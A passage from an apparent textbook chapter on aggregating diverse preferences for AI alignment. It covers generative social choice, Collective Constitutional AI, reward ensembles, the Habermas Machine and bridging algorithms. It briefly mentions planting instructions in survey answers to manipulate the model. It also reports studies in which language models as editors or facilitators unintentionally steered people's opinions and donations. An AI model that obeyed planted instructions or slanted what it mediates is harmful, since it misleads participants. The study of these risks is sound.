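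Whether a set satisfies the condition depends heavily on what counts as approval. If people approve of every answer they value above 0, everyone approves of C, and a set of three wordings of C satisfies the condition. The condition also does little to ensure proportional representation. If each person approves only of her favourite, a set of ten with one statement for A, one for B and eight for C satisfies it.

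Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, therefore proposed a stricter version, balanced justified representation. It uses ratings instead of approvals and matches each person to one statement in the set. Each statement must speak for n/k people, rounded up or down. The set fails if there are a group of at least n/k people, a statement s and a rating level θ such that

- everyone in the group rates s at θ or higher, and
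- everyone in the group has a match that she rates below θ.

In a set of ten, each statement represents ten people, and at most nine of A's 45 supporters may go without a statement for A. The remaining 36 or more need at least four statements. By the same reasoning, B gets at least three statements and C at least two, which leaves the tenth free.

Fish and colleagues give each person a claim to one statement that fits her well, rather than to moderate agreement with the whole set. They chose this because counting agreement with every statement would favour vague, inoffensive ones, much as a single fitted reward favours answers that few people rank last. Under a stronger condition, no large enough group could all prefer some other statement to the ones they were matched with, even if they did not share a rating level. For some populations, no set of statements meets this condition.

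### Generative social choice

Nobody can list every statement that people might want to choose from, so Fish and colleagues search for statements by giving a language model two kinds of query. In a generative query, they give the model a group of people and a number r, and ask for the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. In a discriminative query, they ask how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement.

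The process starts with everyone in the pool and repeats these steps k times:

1. Use a generative query to write a statement for the pool, with r set to n/k, rounded up.
2. Add the statement to the set.
3. Use discriminative queries to find the n/k people in the pool who would rate it highest, and match them to it.
4. Remove those people from the pool.

In the running example, where A, B and C are the only answers, a set of three comes out as follows.

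| Round | Answer added | People it speaks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 34 B-supporters |
| 2 | A | 33 A-supporters |
| 3 | C | 20 C-supporters, 12 A-supporters, 1 B-supporter |

For a set of two, the process first adds B, which 55 people value at 5 or more. The pool then contains all 45 A-supporters and five C-supporters. The process next adds C, the only answer that all 50 value above 0, and leaves out A. If each person could read the answer they liked best from the set, the total value would be 515 for B and C and 630 for A and B. Balanced justified representation permits choosing A and B but does not require it.

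The process is not strategyproof either. If a single A-supporter pretends to value C at 0, all three answers tie in the second round, and A may win the tie.

When both queries are accurate, the process always satisfies balanced justified representation. If a group of at least n/k people all rate some statement s at θ or higher, the whole group is still in the pool at the start of the round in which the first of them leaves. The generative query could have returned s in that round, so the statement it did return must have at least n/k ratings of θ or higher. The people who leave are those who rate that statement highest, so the first member to leave is matched to a statement she rates at θ or higher, which is all that balanced justified representation requires for this group.

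As a group grows, a prompt that describes everyone soon becomes too long for a language model. Fish and colleagues proved that when choosing k statements for n people, no process can guarantee even ordinary justified representation if each generative query covers at most (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people. With five statements and 100 people, that limit is 16 people. If each query covers an eighth of the population, a process choosing five statements for 10,000 people would need at least about 10^72 queries in the worst case.

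These worst cases involve a strange public, in which almost any small set of people has a statement that only they like. If opinions have more structure, the process can use random samples whose size does not depend on the population. The measure of structure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of people for whom some statement could single out any subset, with everyone in the subset rating it above some level and nobody else doing so. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people prefer statements close to their own position, d is 4. The sample must be at most a constant times

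k⁴ · (d + ln(k/δ))

where δ is the chance of failure. For five statements, a d of 4 and a δ of one in a million, this is about 12,000 people times the constant. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for consultations on a national scale, and only with a model that can read thousands of people's views at once.

### The abortion pilot

Fish and colleagues tested the process in August 2024 with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion policy and to rate how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

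For the discriminative query, the model read a person's answers and her ratings of other statements, then predicted her rating of a given statement. On ratings the researchers held back for testing, the predictions were off by 0.93 levels on average. When two actual ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time.

The generative query was harder because GPT-4o wrote good compromises for a group of similar people but was bad at finding such groups. So the researchers used a clustering algorithm to find the groups, had the model write a statement for each, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

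Of the five statements in the final set, three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but said it should be legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 residents then rated these statements and five more that GPT-4o had written in a single attempt after reading everyone's answers. For each set, the researchers assigned 20 raters to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating.

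| Result with 100 new raters | Full process | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 | 78 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a complaint, out of the 20 needed | 5 | 9 |

The last row counts people who could all have done better with the same statement from the other set. Neither set failed this test, although a statement outside both sets might have revealed a failure. Five statements can evidently cover most American opinion on abortion, but the gap between the columns is small, so only a modest part of that success can be credited to the elaborate process. Matching people after seeing their ratings also makes both sets look better than they are.

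An earlier pilot, on a topic closer to AI alignment, involved hundreds of participants and produced five statements about how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

### Word budgets and imperfect predictions

The proof for the original process assumes that the language model never makes mistakes. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) works out how much of the guarantee still holds when it does. The paper also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length, so that each person controls an equal share of the words.

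Suppose the hundred people in the running example share 200 words, or two each. A 40-word statement then needs 20 supporters. The 45 A-supporters have 90 words, enough for a statement of their own, whereas they were not entitled to one when the set was limited to two statements. A statement's length also shows how common its view is. If 90% of people hold one opinion and 10% hold the opposite, two statements of equal length satisfy ordinary justified representation but mislead the reader. The balanced version gives the majority's opinion 90% of the words.

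The revised process asks for statements of many lengths and at many rating levels, and its guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. The largest error in any predicted rating is β. Three other numbers describe the generative query: γ is the share of the best statement's supporters that a generated statement is sure to have, δ is how many rating levels it may fall short, and μ measures how far it undershoots the permitted length. If a group has at least 1/(γμ) times the usual number of people, at least one member gets a statement within 2β + δ levels of the rating that the group could have shared.

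For example, if no prediction is off by more than one level, γ is 0.8 and there are no other errors, the 40-word statement needs 25 supporters instead of 20, and the guarantee allows a shortfall of two levels. No algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than 2β + δ. The guarantee requires a limit, β, on the largest prediction error, but the abortion pilot measured only the average error, which was 0.93 levels. Since β must be at least that large, the permitted shortfall is at least 1.86 levels on a seven-level scale.

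Boehmer and colleagues built the process into a program called PROSE, which needs only some text from each person. They tried it on reviews of birth control and obesity drugs and on comments from a public discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with four simpler methods, including clustering and asking GPT-4o directly.

| Texts | People | Words | PROSE, average score | Best other method | PROSE, justified complaints | Best other method |
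|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, ratings spread evenly | 80 | 160 | 3.42 | 3.14 | 19% | 30% |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 80 | 160 | 3.87 | 3.28 | 14% | 23% |
| Obesity drug | 80 | 160 | 3.39 | 3.20 | 10% | 17% |
| Bowling Green | 41 | 164 | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

Scores run from 1 to 6. The complaints figure is the share of 100 sampled statements where the set did not meet some group's claim to the statement.

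PROSE came first on both measures every time, although on the obesity reviews two of the four differences in average score could be due to chance. But no person rated these statements. GPT-4o scored them, using a different and more expensive prompt than the one PROSE uses. The two prompts' scores correlated only weakly, so at least one of them must predict people's ratings poorly. On the obesity reviews, statements from a request that included none of the reviews still scored 3.15, so the model can do fairly well from its general knowledge of what patients say.

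For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on the finished set alongside statements they wrote themselves. The organisers would adopt the set only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group a justified complaint. This check works even if the model's predictions are poor. It would also catch some attempts to manipulate the model by planting instructions in a survey answer, but only if someone had submitted a better statement for the group that lost out.

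### Collective Constitutional AI

A set of statements can also guide training. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles called a constitution and train a model to prefer answers that follow them. Such a constitution represents the developers' choices. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public for the principles instead.

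The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on a version of Polis, a platform for voting on other people's statements. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements, and demands that training on principles could not meet, such as reporting illegal activity.

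To choose among them, the researchers grouped participants by how they had voted, which produced two opinion groups. They then multiplied each group's probability of agreeing with a statement s:

score(s) = P(agree with s, first group) · P(agree with s, second group)

"Collective Constitutional AI" took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cutoff score was 0.723. To reach it, a statement needs about 85 per cent agreement in each group if both agree equally often, or 72.3 per cent in one group if the other agrees unanimously.

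This rule finds consensus rather than representing everyone. Suppose each of the three groups in the running example agrees with every answer it values above 0. C scores 1, and A and B each score 0 because at least one group rejects them. The constitution would then contain only C, although balanced justified representation requires a set of three to include both A and B. A demand supported by 60 per cent of each group scores only 0.36 and fails.

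The rule also doesn't guarantee that every minority is protected. A minority can block a principle only if the clustering makes it a separate group or if it is a large part of one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That criticism is fair where small minorities are concerned, but an ordinary majority could not impose a principle on the other opinion group. The same cutoff would be stricter with more clusters, since three groups that agree equally often would each need about 90 per cent agreement.

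One reason to prefer consensus here is that a model has to follow all its principles at once, whereas readers can skip a statement that does not represent them. A proportional constitution could require the model both to protect offensive speech and to suppress it. Huang and colleagues left the model to settle conflicts even between principles that most people accept.

The researchers also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so their judgment affected the final text. They then trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public constitution or Anthropic's. The constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

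| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating from human comparisons | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, including disability, age and race. The two models differed by 22 Elo points on harmlessness, a barely statistically significant gap that corresponds to one model winning about 53 per cent of comparisons.

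Principles about how an assistant should behave need not make it share its users' opinions. On political survey questions, the public's model matched the opinions of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less closely. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer more often, which would fit the public's wish for impartiality.

The experiment showed that public input can shape a model without making it less capable. It did not measure whether the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated this. Even a selection rule proven to represent the group would therefore have guaranteed only that the constitution was representative, not that the model followed it.

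### Reward models that match the disagreement

A developer can represent different views with several reward models instead of written principles. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) presents the method mentioned earlier, which fits a small set of weighted reward models, called an ensemble, to the percentage of people who prefer each option in a pair. An ensemble that matches every percentage is pairwise calibrated. The error is the average squared difference between the ensemble's percentages and the population's.

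A fairly small number of rewards is enough to keep the error small. Suppose m people are drawn at random and each is given a reward that matches their preferences. If a share p of the population prefers y to z, the average squared difference between p and the share in the sample is p(1 − p)/m, which is at most 1/(4m). Some sample must do at least as well as the average, so there is always an ensemble of 25 rewards with an average squared error of 0.01 or less, typically a miss of no more than ten percentage points. Finding a perfect ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with the exact percentages known.

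Developers cannot copy people's full preferences because each annotator judges only a few pairs. Halpern and colleagues therefore fit one reward function to the percentages of annotators who chose each option, fit the next to the remaining errors, adjust all the weights and repeat. The method does not require data on who made which choice or on annotators' demographic groups, but it needs several annotators for each pair.

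The tests used four datasets and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On new prompts, two to four rewards had a lower error than any single reward could, and the gains levelled off at around six rewards. For a pair that splits 60 to 40, a single reward has an error of at least 0.16, because it must rank one answer first. This comparison somewhat disadvantages single rewards, since a Bradley–Terry model also predicts a percentage from the gap in scores, and the test ignored that prediction. In one of the datasets, the annotators were models.

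Matching pairs can also misrepresent what people want most. The running example needs three rewards for an exact match. If the developer wants only two, the best fit is this:

| Reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| Ranks A, B, C | 41.7% |
| Ranks C, B, A | 58.3% |

The weights are within 3.3 percentage points of the true figures for A against B and A against C, and within 6.7 points for C against B. But nobody in the example ranks the answers in the order A, B, C, and neither reward ranks B first. An assistant that follows these rewards would never give B, even though B is the favourite of 35 people and has the highest total value. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the number of people who rank each answer first cannot be worked out from pairwise comparisons alone.

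One of the rewards might also be extreme, favouring answers that most people find unacceptable. Halpern and colleagues proved that a developer can remove the rewards that disagree most with the population with only a limited loss of calibration. But a reward may be extreme because it fits badly or because it represents a small minority, and the theorem does not distinguish between the two.

The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward. The assistant can show the policies' answers side by side or merge them into one. In the running example, merging A and B would produce something like C, which sets out both sides. Presenting several views suits advice and brainstorming, where readers have time to compare them.

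Another option is to match the policy to the user's stated preferences. With the three accurate rewards, everyone in the example gets her favourite answer, for a total value of 650, compared with 450 when everyone gets B. That total leaves out people's preferences about what the assistant tells others. Matching can create echo chambers, too.

Finally, the assistant can pick a policy at random according to the weights, which in the example amounts to random dictatorship. Halpern and colleagues recommend this approach for creative work, where assistants tend to repeat a few popular answers. They consider a neutral answer or a refusal often safer on highly contested questions, where aggregation is hardest, so they do not offer the ensemble as a general solution to disagreement.

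### When the system can act only once

Choosing a set of statements postpones the decision if the system must eventually take a single action. For example, a hospital cannot give the same kidney to two patients. Similarly, telling only some users how to build a bomb is not a compromise with people who wanted the assistant to refuse.

Many decisions do not have this form. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that evaluations push models to give a single confident answer even when one isn't needed. They propose that a system first apply firm limits such as safety and privacy, then ask for any missing information. If people still disagree, the system could present several positions, adapt to the user's context or refer the matter to a participatory process. They tested four models on 91 difficult prompts and judged that only 13.7 per cent of the responses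 handled the conflict or uncertainty properly, or 27.2 per cent counting partial successes. They wrote the prompts to demonstrate the problem, so these figures do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

Choices during AI development can also have several parts. Bachmann and colleagues connect stages of development to voting rules that select several options together. A training dataset, for instance, can draw on many sources even if the finished assistant gives a single answer.

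When the system has to take a single action, a representative set can still serve as a shortlist for another mechanism. This keeps a minority's proposal on the agenda, but whether it has any effect depends on the second mechanism. In the running example, a majority vote picks C if the shortlist is B and C, as it would from all three answers, but picks B if the shortlist is A and B. Both shortlists satisfy balanced justified representation, so whoever chooses between them determines whether B or C wins.

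Boehmer and colleagues intend their method to inform political decisions rather than make them, so postponing the choice is an advantage. The people who decide can see which views they are rejecting and roughly how many people hold them. A constitution also postpones the choice, but less openly. Halpern and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that someone still has to use discretion when principles conflict. Unless the developer ranks the principles in advance, the model ranks them separately in each conversation.

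## Deliberation that changes the options before the choice

Generative social choice generates new statements but treats people's views as fixed. In deliberation, people can also change their views, because they hear one another's reasons before anyone counts the votes.

### What a new option can do

Suppose the hundred people in the running example explain why they want their answers, and this leads someone to propose answer D. Answer D asks the reader what matters most to them and then explains which verdict follows.

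| | People | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-supporters | 45 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B-supporters | 35 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| C-supporters | 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Total value | 100 | 180 | 450 | 235 | 525 |

D beats A by 55 to 45, B by 65 to 35 and C by 80 to 20, and it has the highest total value. It is also the Nash solution if everyone values a refusal at 0. Moving a little probability from D to another answer raises the Nash product only if the ratio of that answer's value to D's, averaged over people, is above 1. The average ratio is 0.60 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.46 for C. Every group does better with D than with the Nash lottery over the original three answers, which gave them 1.80, 5.50 and 2.75.

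Some rules still don't elect D, because nobody ranks it first. Plurality picks A, instant runoff picks B, and random dictatorship never picks D. Iterated voting by proxies doesn't elect D either if it starts from truthful votes, because no proxy that wants a different winner can make D win by changing only its own vote.

The example assumes that an answer like D exists. If the best new answer were worth only 1.3 to the A-supporters, B would still have the highest total.

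It also assumes that people's reports about D are stable. The C-supporters prefer D to B by only half a point. If they later lower their value for D to 4.9, B beats D by 55 to 45, while D still beats C and C still beats B. This leaves no Condorcet winner, although D keeps the highest total and remains the Nash solution. The original answers lay on a line, which ruled out such cycles. D cannot be placed on that line, because the A-supporters and the B-supporters both rank it second, ahead of C.

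### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system that searches for statements a divided group can endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Groups of up to five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to each other directly.

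1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A fine-tuned language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A smaller reward model uses each person's opinion to predict how she would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
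5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The system then writes revised statements, and the participants rank these too.
7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The Schulze method resolves cycles by comparing chains of majorities. A chain is only as strong as its narrowest majority, and option X finishes above option Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than any chain from Y to X. In the cycle above, B beats D directly with 55 votes. But D beats C with 80 votes and C beats B with 65, so the chain from D to B has a strength of 65. D therefore finishes above B and wins overall. The method is robust to clones, which matters when one model writes all the candidates.

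The team's later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of the system's success to this simulated election. Generating many statements and choosing well among them mattered more than fine-tuning the model that wrote them.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no better at summarising the opinions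 fairly or including the minority's view. The system produced its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took minutes.

In three sets of groups, participants chose the statement revised after their critiques over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. In another test, run to check whether people simply like whatever they see last, participants ranked revised statements that took their critiques into account above revised statements that did not.

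Opinions also moved. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60. After deliberation, the score rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously on a side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, but they also wrote no critiques, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the group statements. Groups converged to a similar degree when the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that private mediation matters more than who mediates.

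To check whether minorities lost out, the researchers measured where each text lay between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

The team then repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to match the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Separate groups tended to move in the same direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, for example, but views on Brexit did not change.

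Critics have mostly questioned the aim rather than the statistics. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays Volpe's argument that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for good discussion, not as its goal. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the training data, the optimisation target and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the findings as statistically sound but calls for AI that supports the relationships between participants, whereas the machine's participants never meet. The team answers the complaint about consensus by saying that a group statement need not express a single view. It can record where the group agrees and where it remains divided, and leave the decision for later.

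### Rewarding agreement across groups

Bridging methods look for agreement between people who usually disagree. One example is the score that Collective Constitutional AI used to choose its principles, which multiplies the opinion groups' rates of agreement. It comes from Polis, where its name is group-informed consensus. Christopher Small and colleagues described it in 2021:

score(s) = Π over groups of (1 + people who agree) / (2 + people who vote)

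The added 1 and 2 stop a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. Suppose one group has 80 people and another has 20. If 76 people in the large group and two in the small one accept a statement, it has 78 per cent support overall but scores 0.13. If 70 per cent of each group accepts a statement, it scores 0.47.

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, uses a different method. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues explained the algorithm in 2022, when the programme was called Birdwatch. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

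r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

Here μ is a general average and i(u) measures how generous the user is. The numbers f(u) and f(n) place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is large when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, i(n), measures the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint.

This method is called matrix factorisation because it explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers per row and column. The input does not include which side a user is on. The program finds all the numbers together by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is heavier on i(n) than on the viewpoint numbers, so the program attributes ratings to a note's general helpfulness only when shared viewpoints do not explain them. In the basic version, X shows a note as helpful once i(n) reaches 0.40.

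To apply both methods to the running example, we assume people agree with any answer worth at least half as much to them as their favourite. Polis treats the three groups separately. For the other method, we put the A-supporters at −1 on the viewpoint scale and everyone else at +1, set μ to 0.5 and each i(u) to 0, and ignore the penalty. An answer's i(n) is then the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.5.

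| Answer | People who agree | Polis score | f(n) | i(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 0.001 | −0.50 | 0 |
| B | 55 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0.001 | 0.18 | −0.32 |
| D | 100 | 0.909 | 0 | 0.50 |

D wins easily under both. B has a majority, but its support comes from one side, so its i(n) is no higher than A's. Even if 90 of the 100 raters were on B's side and B had 90 per cent approval, its i(n) would still be 0.

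Both methods can find D only after someone has written it. They also give each side something close to a veto, so an accurate note can fail because one side dislikes what it reveals. A user can also manipulate the result by rating many notes as her opponents would and then supporting a note from her own side, so that her support looks like agreement across the divide.

### The moral graph

In the 2024 paper *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed collecting people's values instead of their preferences between answers. They defined a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice.

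Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Full-Stack Alignment*. A recorded preference might reflect a considered value, an addiction or social pressure, and a ranking does not show which. Rankings also leave out people's reasons. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants to limit harmful speech to protect human dignity. The two groups could debate those reasons and perhaps reconcile them, but preference data would show only that they rank the options differently.

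The procedure has three steps:

1. A chatbot shows a participant a difficult request to an AI system and asks how the system should respond. It keeps asking about her reasons until it can write a short card describing the value behind them.
2. Participants read stories about a person who moved from one value to another in the same situation, and judge whether that person became wiser.
3. Where enough participants agree, the graph gets an arrow from the earlier value to the wiser one.

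Each arrow applies only in a particular context. Frankness may be the wiser value when someone asks about a business plan, but not when they have just lost a relative. To respond to a request, a developer would look up the values that participants judged wisest for its context.

In the running example, A's supporters might want a verdict because they value frankness, while C's supporters want readers to think for themselves. Participants from both groups might agree that it is wiser to help readers see what the answer depends on. That value favours D, even if nobody has written it yet.

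Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. The highest-ranked values often came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, although the researchers had not given anyone extra weight. These results are encouraging for such a divisive subject, but they mostly measure satisfaction and do not establish that a model trained on the graph would give better answers.

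The work received funding from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, which supported ten teams in 2023. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the programme and found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions. The paper encourages other kinds of participation, perhaps starting outside the technology industry.

### Can the mediator steer the group?

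A mediator that writes the options can influence the result without changing any votes. Suppose the mediator proposes a variant of D that is worth 2 to the A-supporters, 9 to the B-supporters and 5.5 to the C-supporters. This variant also beats A, B and C by the same margins as D. If the mediator never writes D, the A-supporters get one point less than D would have given them and have no way to find out.

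Language models can introduce such a slant by accident. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

Small shifts can accumulate when people keep reading edited messages. In one case of the paper's mathematical model, everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. People give 20 per cent of the weight to their original opinion and the rest to what they read from others. If the system moves each message a tenth of the way towards 1, a single edit changes 0.5 to 0.55, but opinions eventually settle at about 0.64.

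*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found that AI facilitators steered live discussions. In two studies, 879 people in groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide real money among charities. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but two styles of facilitator lowered the Global Fund for Women's share by 5.5 and 3.8 percentage points. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more prominence by repeating them in summaries. The analysis was exploratory, so the sizes of the shifts are less certain than the finding that neutral-sounding summaries can redirect money.

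Tessler and colleagues tested for this problem in their citizens' assembly. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side were not significantly more likely to move to that side, but the estimated effect was positive, so the test does not rule out a modest influence. The Habermas Machine also protects participants better than a live chat does, because they rank several statements and can criticise the winner. Letting them add their own statements would protect them further.

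### Can agreement be empty?

The easiest statement to agree on may be one that says very little. Suppose the mediator replaces D with a platitude worth 1.1 to the A-supporters, 2.1 to the B-supporters and 5.1 to the C-supporters. Everyone ranks it where they ranked D, so any rule that uses only rankings gives the same result for both, and the platitude wins every head-to-head vote by the same margins as D. But its total value is 225, less than half of D's and lower than even C's 235.

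Ratings can show whether a group statement is empty. Participants in the Habermas Machine study rated how strongly they endorsed each statement and how good its argument was, and they rated the machine's statements above the human mediators' on both. This is good evidence that the machine's statements were not empty in groups of five. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

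One proposal is to divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. However, a view held by one person at each table might disappear in the first round, even though 100 people share it.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence about AI systems and vague language. In the study, people and AI agents repeatedly described an abstract shape until they settled on shared wording. When one participant in eight was an AI agent, about 80 per cent of the final descriptions compared the shape to something familiar, such as a rabbit. When three in four were agents, only 5 per cent did, and the group mostly listed triangles and squares. The agents were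 participants rather than mediators, so the result is a reason to test large deliberations for vagueness but doesn't prove that they will have this problem.

### Do people learn, or give in?

People may move towards a group statement because it taught them something or because they feel outnumbered. Either explanation could produce the pattern in the Habermas Machine experiments, where majorities grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the discussions that began with a disagreement and minorities grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

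Some of the evidence suggests that participants were learning rather than conforming. They wrote in private, and in surveys they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They also did not move further towards the majority when they saw more statements that leaned its way. But *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system gives participants no information beyond each other's opinions. They can therefore learn only what someone in the group already knows. The researchers also measured opinions straight after the discussions, and some of the changes may not have lasted.

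Learning is easier to detect when a question has a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups with an AI facilitator chose the correct candidate 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.6 per cent for groups on their own. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) found that a facilitator mainly changed which information entered the discussion, not how the group used it. The facilitator's public requests for people to speak could also add social pressure and make them uncomfortable, which is a point in favour of private mediation.

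Feeling included is not good evidence of having had influence. Parisi and colleagues found that many participants preferred AI facilitators because everyone seemed to be heard, but people's shares of the conversation were no more equal than they were without one.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, since few people have time to read and reply as a discussion develops. But a representative may change its position even though the person it represents has learned nothing and would not agree to the change.

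### The voting rule inside the procedure

Deliberation usually leaves some disagreement, so someone still has to choose a rule for combining preferences. If the C-supporters lower their value for D to 4.9, A wins under plurality, B under instant runoff and D under the Schulze method. The moral graph has the same problem, because majority judgments about which value is wiser could also form a cycle.

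Deliberation can make the choice of rule matter less. Christian List and colleagues reported in 2013 that people's preferences came closer to being single-peaked after they took part in deliberative polls, in which a representative sample discusses an issue with balanced information. Such preferences make majority cycles less likely. But a new option can also make a cycle possible where it wasn't before, as D shows.

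The Habermas Machine selects statements by an explicit rule that outsiders can inspect and replace. An earlier version could maximise either average predicted approval or the approval of the most dissatisfied participant. But the predictions are harder to inspect. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues noted that a model may misread people who write in non-standard English, and suggested letting participants see and correct its predictions. Participants cannot fully correct such errors by voting, because they choose only among statements that have already won the simulated election.

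The impossibility theorems also apply to the whole procedure, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure relies on people stating their opinions sincerely. The critique stage may give participants a reason to be insincere, because revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. Someone who found the first statement acceptable might therefore get one they prefer by objecting to it.
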